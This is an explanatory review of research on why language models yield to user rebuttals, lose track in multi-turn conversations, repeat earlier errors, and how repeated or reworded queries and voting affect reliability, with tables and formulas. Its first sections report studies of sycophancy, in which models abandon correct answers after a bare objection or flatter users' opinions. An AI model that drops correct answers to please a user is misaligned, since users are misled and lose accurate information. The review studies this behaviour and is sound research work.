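The usual explanation for why models yield is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the language model is trained to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people like replies that defer to them, the model learns to defer. There is some evidence that they do. Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply, and that preference-predicting models often score such a reply higher too. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which supports this explanation, acknowledges that earlier work had not traced the whole path from people's comparisons to the model's behaviour.

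*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looks for the effect in three families of small models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The table shows how often the models abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions after a rebuttal.

| Model | After pre-training (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After preference training (%) | Final version (%) |
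|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies. Preference training, which came afterwards, lowered the rate in two model families and raised it by 3.3 points in the third. The researchers also measured agreement with users' opinions and flattery in personal advice. Across the nine combinations of test and model family, preference training increased sycophancy in four, by 4.2 points on average.

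*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. When a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, models that had only been pre-trained mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than the pre-trained model it came from, even when the researchers compared answers held with similar confidence.

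The two studies disagree about pre-trained models, perhaps because they challenged the models differently. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, and had another model judge the written replies. Pre-trained models aren't built for conversation, and many of their replies were malformed. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the probabilities of the answer letters directly.

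In both studies, much of the yielding was already present after supervised fine-tuning. There is therefore fairly good evidence that training a model as an assistant makes it give way to a bare objection, but weak evidence that preference training is the main cause. Human approval may still have an indirect effect, because other models that had been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

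### Driving to the car wash

A model may be less likely to correct a wrong answer if it has argued for it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user wanted to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Without further instructions, the model recommended walking in all 20 trials, usually because the distance was short. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20.

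Jo also tried a prompt that made the model set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. With this prompt, the model was right in 17 of 20 trials and corrected two of its three errors after the follow-up question. When the prompt also included details about the user and the car, the model was right in 19 of 20 trials and did not correct its one error.

The finding about argued answers is based on four failures, two of which the model corrected. With the less structured prompts, it corrected 53 of 54. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.01), but four cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The instruction to use the four-part structure also still applied during the follow-up, so the earlier argument may not be the only cause. As Jo acknowledges, the follow-up was a leading question that pointed directly at the mistake,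 so the high correction rate doesn't show how often the model would have corrected itself after a plain "Are you sure?"

Huang and Zhang ran a more controlled test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long arithmetic problems. They placed an answer in the conversation as the model's own, with or without full working, and then challenged it. The challenge raised the rate at which the model abandoned a right answer by 4 to 6 points when the conversation included correct working, and by 17 to 32 points when it included only the result. Flawed working also reduced the effect of disputing a wrong answer, by 29 to 41 points compared with a wrong result shown without working.

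The model still did better than chance at telling flawed working from correct working. It gave up the flawed working in 57% and 38% of replies to the two disputes, and the correct working in only 6% and 4%. But on new problems, correct working no longer clearly protected the answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite effect when the user stated an opposing opinion. Written reasons can make an answer more stable, but not in every model or under every challenge.

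### Why models both keep and drop answers

Yao and colleagues separate two quantities that a flip rate mixes together. The first is the lead of the model's own answer over the one the user suggests:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

The second is the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

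In an invented example, a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and an alternative 10%. The natural log of their ratio is log 8, or about 2.1. A challenge that shifts this value by 3 towards the alternative puts the alternative ahead. If the model can see that it gave the first answer, and this raises the starting value by 1.5 to about 3.6, the same challenge leaves the first answer ahead. The model then favours its own answer too much and also gives too much weight to disagreement, and whether it changes its answer depends on which effect is larger. Gemma showed both tendencies in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

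A model is therefore most likely to keep its answer when nobody disagrees, its earlier answer is visible, and it was confident in that answer. In the study by Huang and Zhang, an opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often on stories where a model's own answers varied than on stories where they were always the same.

High confidence doesn't always stop a model from changing its answer, however. In the study by Yao and colleagues, when an objection named an alternative, most of the models with further training gave up high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones. In Lee's experiment, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

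None of these conditions reliably shows whether an answer is correct. Seeing its own answer makes a model keep wrong answers as well as right ones. Confidence is related to accuracy, but models can be confidently wrong. An objection is evidence of an error only if people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. In the tests, a challenge followed every answer, so it was not evidence of an error.

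Real users probably object more often when an answer is wrong, so a model should give objections some weight. If users object to 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a model that was 90% sure of its answer should be about 69% sure after an objection, which is still enough to keep the answer.

When a model changes its answer, the new answer is more likely to be an improvement if the model checks its work. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a calculation in 15% of its replies without a challenge, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil challenges. Between 85% and 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any calculation, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

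Lee found that models need enough tokens to do this checking. When Qwen3-4B could use at most 96 tokens to respond to a challenge, it corrected 12.3% of its errors on MMLU and abandoned 8.4% of its right answers, and its accuracy hardly changed. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. But Lee had not let the model reason before giving its first answer, so the reply to the challenge was its first chance to work through the question. A neutral request to do so might have helped just as much.

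## How earlier replies affect the rest of a conversation

In most conversations nobody challenges the model. The user starts with a rough request, then adds details and asks follow-up questions over several messages. The model replies to each message using the information it has so far, and its replies stay in the context. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models do much worse when an instruction is spread over several messages than when it is given all at once.

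### Instructions in pieces

The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into short pieces, which they call shards. One was a school arithmetic problem: Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so how long will it take before he has 60? In the sharded conversation, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then adds, one message at a time, that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

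A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next and worded it to fit the conversation, revealing at most one per message. The model under test could ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer at any turn. The conversation ended when an attempt was correct or the pieces ran out, so a model often had several chances to answer, compared with only one when it was given the complete instruction.

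Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, running each instruction ten times in each condition, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations in total. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. This is a relative fall, so a score of 90 would drop to about 55. Every model did worse on every task. The table shows the scores, out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test.

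| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Write commands for other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Solve a school arithmetic problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summarise about 20 documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

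The middle column is a control, because splitting an instruction also rewords it and might lose information. Models that received all the pieces as one list still scored 95.1% as high as with the original, so most of the loss must come from spreading the pieces over several turns. When the researchers split 31 of the instructions into anything from two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse even with just two turns.

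Translation was an exception. The same two models translated a German document just as well when they received it two sentences at a time. A new sentence hardly changes the translation of the earlier ones, whereas a new condition can change a whole program or calculation.

The test's use of simulated users is a weakness because real users behave differently. The researchers read 200 of the conversations and found that mistakes in the simulation had disadvantaged the model in only about 2% of them, but they expect real conversations to go worse, because real users can be unclear and may never supply everything the model needs. However, real users also point out wrong answers, which the simulated user did not do, so the effect in ordinary use could be larger or smaller.

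### Lower ability or lower reliability

A model may score 60 instead of 90 because it can no longer do some tasks at all, or because it now does most of them only some of the time. To separate these possibilities, Laban and colleagues calculated two numbers from the ten scores for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model performs in good conversations, and unreliability is the gap in performance between good and bad ones. The table adapts the researchers' illustration, with ten instructions and ten runs of each.

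| Result | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves nine instructions every time and one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Solves six instructions every time and four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Solves nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The actual results were closer to the last row. When the instruction came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical instruction, the best and worst conversations scored about 50 points apart. The models could still do most of the tasks, but whether they succeeded depended heavily on how the conversation went.

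These measures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. In four of the six tasks an answer is either right or wrong, so any instruction that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. A fall from ten successes to eight therefore counts entirely as lost reliability. The result does show that models seldom failed an instruction on every run.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces unreliability much less in a conversation than with a single question. For GPT-4o, it cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the model received the complete instruction at once. When the instruction came in pieces over several turns, unreliability fell from 41.0 at temperature 1 to 29.7 with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Even at zero, small numerical differences can change a token in an early reply, and every later turn then builds on the changed reply.

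### Answers that come too early

The snowball problem shows how an early answer can cause trouble. The first four messages establish that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which gives three hours. The last message adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour, so the pile grows by only 12 an hour and the right answer is five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" must now revise a finished solution in its context, while a model that waited only has to do the calculation.

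In the programming and arithmetic tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so differences between the problems may explain part of this gap.

Models also seem to keep building on their earlier attempts. In most tasks, answers grew longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even working programs were longer, averaging 850 characters compared with 668. Laban and colleagues think the models fill gaps in the instruction with assumptions, then fail to remove those assumptions when the user supplies the real details.

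Repeating all the pieces in a last message gives better evidence that the earlier conversation itself lowers a model's score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the pieces one at a time and 76.6 when the user then repeated them all. It scored 90.9 when given the same list without the earlier conversation. Nearly half of the loss remained even though the last message contained everything the model needed.

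The two reasoning models in the test did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 lost 36% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models, and the researchers suggest that longer replies introduce more assumptions.

### Replaying a conversation without the replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models. When the instruction came in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, the two recent models. They fell by 0.193 for the older GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for the small Qwen3-14B. These are absolute differences, so they aren't directly comparable with the 39% in the original study. Li, Li and colleagues also limited each output to 1,000 tokens, and scores might fall less if models had more room to reason.

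Their main experiment tested whether the model's own replies cause the loss. They kept the user's messages in each finished conversation and replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer. Since the user's messages did not change, both versions of the conversation contained the same information about the task.

Across 2,973 conversations, removing the model's earlier replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577. The gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is statistically significant but only about a seventh of the average loss. Most of the loss may remain partly because the final message often contains just one small detail, and the model has to gather the rest from several earlier messages. Removing the replies also removes any useful work in them, so the average gain understates the harm from bad replies.

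The edited conversations were also shorter, which could have raised scores by itself. To check, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Across the 264 conversations in this test, the short replacements raised scores by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068, so the gain must come from removing the replies' content rather than from shortening the context.

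The average change is small because large changes in both directions offset each other. The table covers the 1,924 conversations in which the final answer was simply right or wrong.

| Original final answer | Right after the replacement | Wrong after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Right (1,329) | 1,134 | 195 |
| Wrong (595) | 303 | 292 |

Replacing the replies corrected 50.9% of the wrong answers but made 14.7% of the right ones wrong. Right answers had outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one, so their share rose only from 69% to 75%.

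Some of these changes are probably run-to-run variation. Li and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, but they did not report how often the final answer changes when the model regenerates it from the unedited history. A conversation that failed by chance may succeed on a second attempt regardless of the edit. This matters more for the rates of rescue and harm than for the average gain, because the rescue rate covers only conversations that had failed and the harm rate only those that had succeeded, while the average includes both.

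DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its replies, by 0.149. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks where the model had to write commands for other software, but lowered them by 0.133 where it had to write a program. An earlier attempt at a program may contain a good deal of correct code. The replacement text may also lower scores, because a model that sees itself answer "Acknowledged" several times may do so again. Still, the results give no reason to think that a model's earlier replies are always a burden, since they often contain work that it needs as well as text that misleads it.

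### Conversations with real users

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used logs of real conversations with chatbots, because people don't usually break an arithmetic problem into five messages. For each user message after the first, they gave GPT-5.2 and three smaller reasoning models the message with different versions of the conversation history, and had GPT-5 judge which reply was better.

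In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with UMAP, a method for turning complex data into a two-dimensional map. Three messages later, the user wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming a similar method. The model's t-SNE code kept the Jaccard metric, the distance measure from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. When the earlier reply was removed from its context, the model wrote correct code.

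Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for the spread of errors, invented facts or habits of style from a model's earlier replies to its later ones. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and it found pollution in 104 of them (14.3%) and in 59 of the 150 conversations. The most common form was sticking to an earlier interpretation after the user had asked for something else. Carrying over unsuitable code came next, followed by repeating an invented fact.

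The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, taken from Wikipedia or from collections of code. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge found no pollution in the new versions of the replies it had previously flagged in these three categories. This suggests that a long context alone is not the cause, but the result was almost guaranteed. Without the earlier replies, there is no old code or invented fact to carry over, so a new mistake wouldn't count as pollution. The new replies could still have contained errors.

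In the main comparison, models did surprisingly well with much less history:

| What the model could see | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| Only the most recent message and reply before the current message | Often about as good |
| Only the user's messages | Modestly worse |
| Only the current message | Much worse |

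Summaries worked well partly because they stopped models from repeating themselves, and replies became about 25% shorter. Many follow-up messages also need little history, and an estimated 36.4% make sense without any of the earlier conversation. Others depend on a specific reply, as when a user writes "the second one is not working" about a list of references.

In most of these tests, the current model had not written the earlier replies, which came from the logs. When models saw their own replies, removing those replies often made no clear difference to quality. Another language model judged the answers, though it agreed with human annotators at least 90% of the time. The study supports the finding from sharded conversations that earlier replies can do harm, but in ordinary use the harm seems concentrated in a minority of turns.

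Huang and colleagues also removed the model's earlier replies from sharded arithmetic conversations, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the recovered cases, the model had originally invented a detail in an early turn and carried it through to a wrong answer. In another, it had concluded from flawed reasoning in an earlier turn that the problem was impossible.

### Errors that lead to more errors

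A wrong reply can also make a model more likely to make mistakes later, even on questions that don't depend on that reply. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

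The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make all later turns wrong. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The models became less accurate as that share increased.

Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier total was correct, so the long context alone reduced their accuracy. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 remained almost perfect with a correct history. But their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors, so greater size did not protect them from self-conditioning.

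This probably happens because a language model learns to continue text in the most probable way. If a transcript is full of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation. The same tendency helps when a user includes a few correct examples in a prompt, because the model follows their pattern.

A simple invented model shows how such errors can build up. Suppose a model makes errors at a base rate b, and the errors in its history add c times their share of the earlier answers. In the long run, the share of errors e settles where:

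e = b + c × e, so e = b / (1 − c)

If the base rate is 2%, the model ends up with errors in 4% of its answers when c is 0.5 and in 20% when c is 0.9. A model that rarely makes a mistake at the start of a conversation may therefore make many by the end, even though the task has not become harder.

Sinha and colleagues found that the effect disappeared in the models they tested when the models wrote a reasoning trace before each answer. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that did this were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The researchers suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result instead of continuing the pattern, and the software removes old traces, so the model works on each turn more independently. The traces did not refer to the models' earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by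 step did not remove the effect. Asking them to check their answers helped only partly, but removing the earlier history did help.

### Newer evidence on repeated mistakes

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found that thinking does not always protect a model from the influence of an earlier wrong answer. They planted a wrong answer as the model's reply, had the user ask the same question again, and repeated this up to five times before the model could answer for itself. The user never said the answer was wrong. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could use up to 2,048 tokens to think.

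On 43 problems about shapes, the planted answers lowered accuracy by 37% on average, and all three models did worse. On programming problems, accuracy fell by 36% on average after five wrong replies. Each model's 50 programming problems were ones it had failed on its first attempt, so this result applies to problems the models already found hard. In a separate test of three small models on multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24% to 62% after five.

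These results don't directly contradict those of Sinha and colleagues, because the tasks differ. In the running-total test, each turn brought a new word, so a model could ignore its earlier answers and still do the task. Nam and colleagues repeated the same question, so the planted reply was an answer to it. To answer correctly, the model had to contradict something it appeared to have said several times. Thinking may therefore stop a model from becoming generally careless without stopping it from repeating a particular wrong answer. However, Gemini had a fairly small allowance for thinking, and the researchers did not test whether a larger one would help.

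After ten planted replies, at least 75% of the small models' wrong answers matched the planted one, even though the researchers had picked it at random from the wrong options. How well a model originally did on a question was a poor predictor of whether it would resist the planted answer.

The researchers use the term "pigeonholing" for a wider effect, in which examples in the context narrow a model's answers even when the examples are good. They collected 50 replies to each request in a set of real user requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an average of 49.4 different replies per request without any history, but only 7.9 when the conversation already contained five copies of one of its own replies. The average fell from 42.4 to 17.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 48.5 to 45.6 for GPT-4.1. Repeating an answer to a repeated question is often reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who asks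 again because they want another idea.

The same study included controversial claims on which each model usually took one side. The models switched sides in 28% of replies when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's opinion. When it appeared as neither, they took the opposite side less than 5% of the time. The difference between the first two rates fits the choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma, although here the answer shown as the model's own was one it would seldom have chosen.

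Training can reduce the effect of wrong earlier replies. Nam and colleagues trained small models on questions with planted wrong answers and rewarded them for answering correctly anyway. When the context contained wrong earlier replies, these models scored 43% higher on average than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But they did not reliably become better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts. Ignoring a planted error only requires an ability the model already has, but a model may make its own mistake because it can't solve the question.

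### Behaviour that persists from turn to turn

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether models keep behaving as they did in the previous turn. Their method, History-Echoes, treats a conversation as a Markov chain with two states. For example, the model either refuses a request or doesn't. The researchers count how often it stays in each state from one turn to the next and add the two probabilities:

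S = P(refuses | refused last time) + P(complies | complied last time)

If history has no influence and the requests are unrelated, the chance of refusing is p whatever happened before, so the sum is p + (1 − p) = 1. A sum above 1 means the model tends to stay in the same state.

The researchers tested three models with publicly available weights on factual questions, harmful requests and questions in which the user suggests an answer. The sum averaged 1.31. It was highest for refusals, at 1.57 and 1.59 on the two sets of requests, and was about 1.12 for factual errors.

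However, the researchers put similar questions one after another, and this alone can push the sum above 1. Suppose half of the conversations contain clearly harmful requests, which a model refuses 90% of the time, and half contain mild ones, which it refuses 10% of the time. Suppose also that its earlier replies have no effect. A refusal then usually means that the conversation is about something harmful, so the chance of another refusal is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a compliant reply, the chance of another is also 0.82, so the sum is 1.64, higher than any average in the study.

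Simhi and colleagues did two things that help separate these explanations. First, they shuffled the questions, and the average sum fell to 1.06. For factual errors it was 1.00 and 1.01, so the effect disappeared. They conclude that history matters mainly when a conversation stays on one topic. But shuffling would also lower the sum if most of the original effect came from the similarity of the questions.

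Their other test is more informative because it compared answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour, so the question's difficulty could not explain a difference. They ran this test only on Llama-3.1-8B. The two probabilities added up to between 1.03 and 1.20 across the six datasets, with an average of 1.10. That suggests that earlier behaviour does influence the next answer, but much less than 1.31 implies. Even 1.10 may be slightly too high, because the preceding question still varied and its content could have affected the next answer.

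Simhi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the factual questions and the suggested answers. The sums ranged from 0.99 to 1.40, but similar questions again followed one another, so it is unclear how much of the excess comes from the conversation history.

The researchers also offer a geometric explanation, in which the model is trapped in one region. They averaged a model's activations separately for when it showed a behaviour and when it didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. Larger angles went with larger sums, with a correlation of 0.78. But when they shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same while the sums fell almost to 1. A large angle is therefore not enough to keep a model in the same state, and the researchers acknowledge they have not shown that the geometry causes the persistence.

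### Finding the reply that did the damage

If earlier replies can both help and harm, it would be best to remove only the harmful ones. Li and colleagues tested how much a single reply matters, using 237 sharded conversations in which the model did clearly worse than with the complete instruction. In each conversation, they replaced one intermediate reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and let the model rewrite everything after it.

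On average, replacing a reply improved the result in 31.5% of cases, made no difference in 57.6% and made it worse in 10.8%. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement helped. That share is high partly because each conversation had about six replies to replace and the researchers had selected conversations that went badly. When they reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs. A reply's position had little relation to its importance, so a rule such as "delete the oldest replies" would not find the harmful ones.

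*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes a way to find an earlier misunderstanding after a conversation has gone wrong. In the paper's example, a user who wants a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant takes this to mean a departure before 6 p.m. It then considers only flights the user can't take. The user will reject every suggestion, but a rejection doesn't show which earlier message the assistant misunderstood.

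Their method, Loci, works backwards from the flights the user might want. For each possible flight, it checks which of the assistant's earlier conclusions would have to be wrong. The probability that a conclusion is wrong is the total probability of all the flights that it rules out. Suppose the assistant has concluded that the flight must leave before 6 p.m., be direct and cost less than $300. In this invented case, the remaining possibilities after a rejection are:

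| Flights the user might want | Probability | Conclusions that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 p.m., direct, under $300 | 60% | Time |
| Before 6 p.m., direct, over $300 | 30% | Price |
| After 6 p.m., direct, over $300 | 10% | Time and price |

The conclusion about time has a 70% chance of being wrong, and the one about price has a 40% chance. These add up to more than 100% because both can be wrong at once. Loci deletes a conclusion that is very likely to be wrong, asks the user about one that is moderately likely to be wrong, and otherwise keeps it. Deleting everything would also remove the misunderstanding, but the assistant would then have to ask again about things it had understood correctly.

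In conversations where the misunderstandings arose naturally, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional exchanges to reach the right answer than the best alternative that Morosini and colleagues tested. The method needs a list of possible answers and a record of what the assistant concluded at each step. It also depends on the user answering its checks reliably. A search for a flight can meet these conditions, but an open-ended conversation about a difficult decision usually has no list of possible answers.

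## What one query can establish, and how to ask again

A single answer from a language model is one sample from the answers it could give across all the ways the user might have worded the question and repeated runs of each wording. It proves that the model can give that answer but is weak evidence of how often it does. If a model answers "yes" once, the exact 95% confidence interval for its rate of "yes" with that wording runs from 2.5% to 100%. Five identical answers raise the lower end to 48%, and ten raise it to 69%.

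### Repeating a question and rewording it

More answers help less if they all come from the same wording. In the earlier example with five paraphrases, the model said "yes" 70% of the time overall, with a variance of 0.052 between wordings and an average variance of 0.158 between runs. Suppose a user tries to estimate that 70% by picking w wordings at random from a large set like these five and running each one r times. The variance of the estimate is:

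variance = 0.052 / w + 0.158 / (w × r)

The typical error in the table is the square root of the variance, in percentage points.

| Queries | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.210 | 46 |
| Ten runs of one wording | 0.068 | 26 |
| Unlimited runs of one wording | 0.052 | 23 |
| Two runs of each of five wordings | 0.026 | 16 |
| One run of each of ten wordings | 0.021 | 14 |

Repeating a question averages out random variation between runs, but not the error due to its particular wording. After three runs of one wording, the two errors are about equal, so further runs help little. Asking once with each of ten wordings gives a typical error little more than half as large as asking ten times with one wording.

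### Voting on the answer

A user usually wants an answer instead of a percentage, and can take the most common one from several runs. If each run independently says "yes" with probability p, the chance that at least three out of five do so is:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

When p = 0.7, five runs produce a majority for "yes" 84% of the time. But a user who chooses the fourth paraphrase, where p = 0.3, will get that majority only 16% of the time, because voting makes whichever answer the wording already favours more likely. Five runs of a single wording produce a majority for "yes" 75% of the time, averaged over the five paraphrases, while one run of each paraphrase does so 88% of the time.

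Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of vote for language models in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The model works through a problem several times at a temperature above zero, and the software discards the working and counts the final answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school arithmetic from 56.5% to 74.4%. The guide adds that a vote can succeed even when a model is right only 30% of the time, because the right answer can still be the most common if the wrong ones scatter over many values.

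Voting over many runs can also make a right answer less likely. Suppose a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 40% of the time. A vote over many runs is then almost never right. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers the chance of a right answer on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. With 64 samples per question, it did so on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, counting even very small losses. The gains on other questions were larger, so voting still raised average accuracy over a single query, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Both are small models without reasoning traces, and the questions are very hard for them.

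Voting among repeated answers adds little when a strong model is answering easy questions. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a second model picking the most consistent answer. Accuracy rose from 98% with one attempt to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one. With 20 attempts per question, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points on 250 questions that combine facts from several documents, a gain of one question. Loo also argues that too many attempts can do harm, because Flash-Lite's mathematics score dipped slightly after 15 attempts. A dip that small may well be chance.

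Voting over very few runs is no safer than relying on one. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), voting over three runs lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on a test of common sense and 2.5 points on GPQA, at roughly triple the cost.

Software can use fewer samples by stopping once the answers converge. Loo cites a 2023 method that did this with up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. Bahuguna tried a similar rule, which accepted the most common of eight answers if at least 75% agreed and otherwise took a vote over 64. It was about as accurate as always using 64 samples, and needed on average 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama. It did not avoid the questions on which voting does harm.

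### Voting across wordings

Researchers have also combined answers to different wordings. In *DAIL* (2023), ChatGPT paraphrased a text and classified each version, and the most common label became the final answer. For example, it labeled the film review "A well acted and well intentioned snoozer" neutral, but it labeled at least two of its paraphrases negative, which was correct. Accuracy was higher when the labels for the different versions agreed more.

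*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes a variant for factual questions that uses five phrasings of each question. Its measure of confidence is the share of phrasings that lead to the chosen answer, so four out of five gives 80%. The software can decline to answer if too few answers match. Someone using a chat assistant can similarly treat an answer that changes with the phrasing as unsettled.

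Voting needs answers that a program or a reader can match. It works for an option letter or a date, but two essays on whether to change careers will never be identical, and even short answers can differ in form. Semantic entropy, a measure introduced by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar in 2022, therefore first groups answers with the same meaning:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose that out of ten answers, three are "USA", three are "the United States" and four are "Canada". If we count these as three different answers, the entropy is 1.09. If we group the first two, because they mean the same thing, it falls to 0.67. If all ten answers meant the same thing, it would be zero.

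Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether a fixed number of samples reveals more when the samples are spread across several wordings. They turned each answer into a vector and used the spread of the vectors to measure uncertainty. They scored this measure by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%.

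| GPT-3.5 on trivia questions | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| 6 samples of one wording | 79.0 |
| 1 sample of each of 6 wordings | 84.9 |
| 12 samples of one wording | 83.5 |
| 3 samples of each of 4 wordings | 87.4 |

Six samples with different wordings thus did slightly better than twelve with the same wording. On a second set of questions, taken from real web searches, the gain with six samples was smaller, from 66.8% to 69.6%. Raising the temperature to get more varied answers reduced accuracy, but paraphrasing did not.

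The benefit depended on the model. With twelve samples of trivia answers, the chat version of Llama 2 improved from 79.2% to 83.6% when the samples covered six wordings, while the version without chat training improved only from 87.5% to 88.1%. Cox and colleagues suggest that training a model as an assistant makes it more sensitive to wording. All three models are several generations old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current ones. But the reason for the gain still applies wherever wording matters, because repeated samples of one wording can't show that another would have produced a different answer.

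### Agreement without correctness

Even perfect agreement across repeated runs shows only what a model tends to answer. In the gene study *When Stability Fails*, three models each listed the top 20 borderline genes ten times, and no model's list changed. The table shows how these lists compared with the ranking from DESeq2, a standard statistical program. The overlap is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

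| Model | Overlap between its own ten lists | Overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

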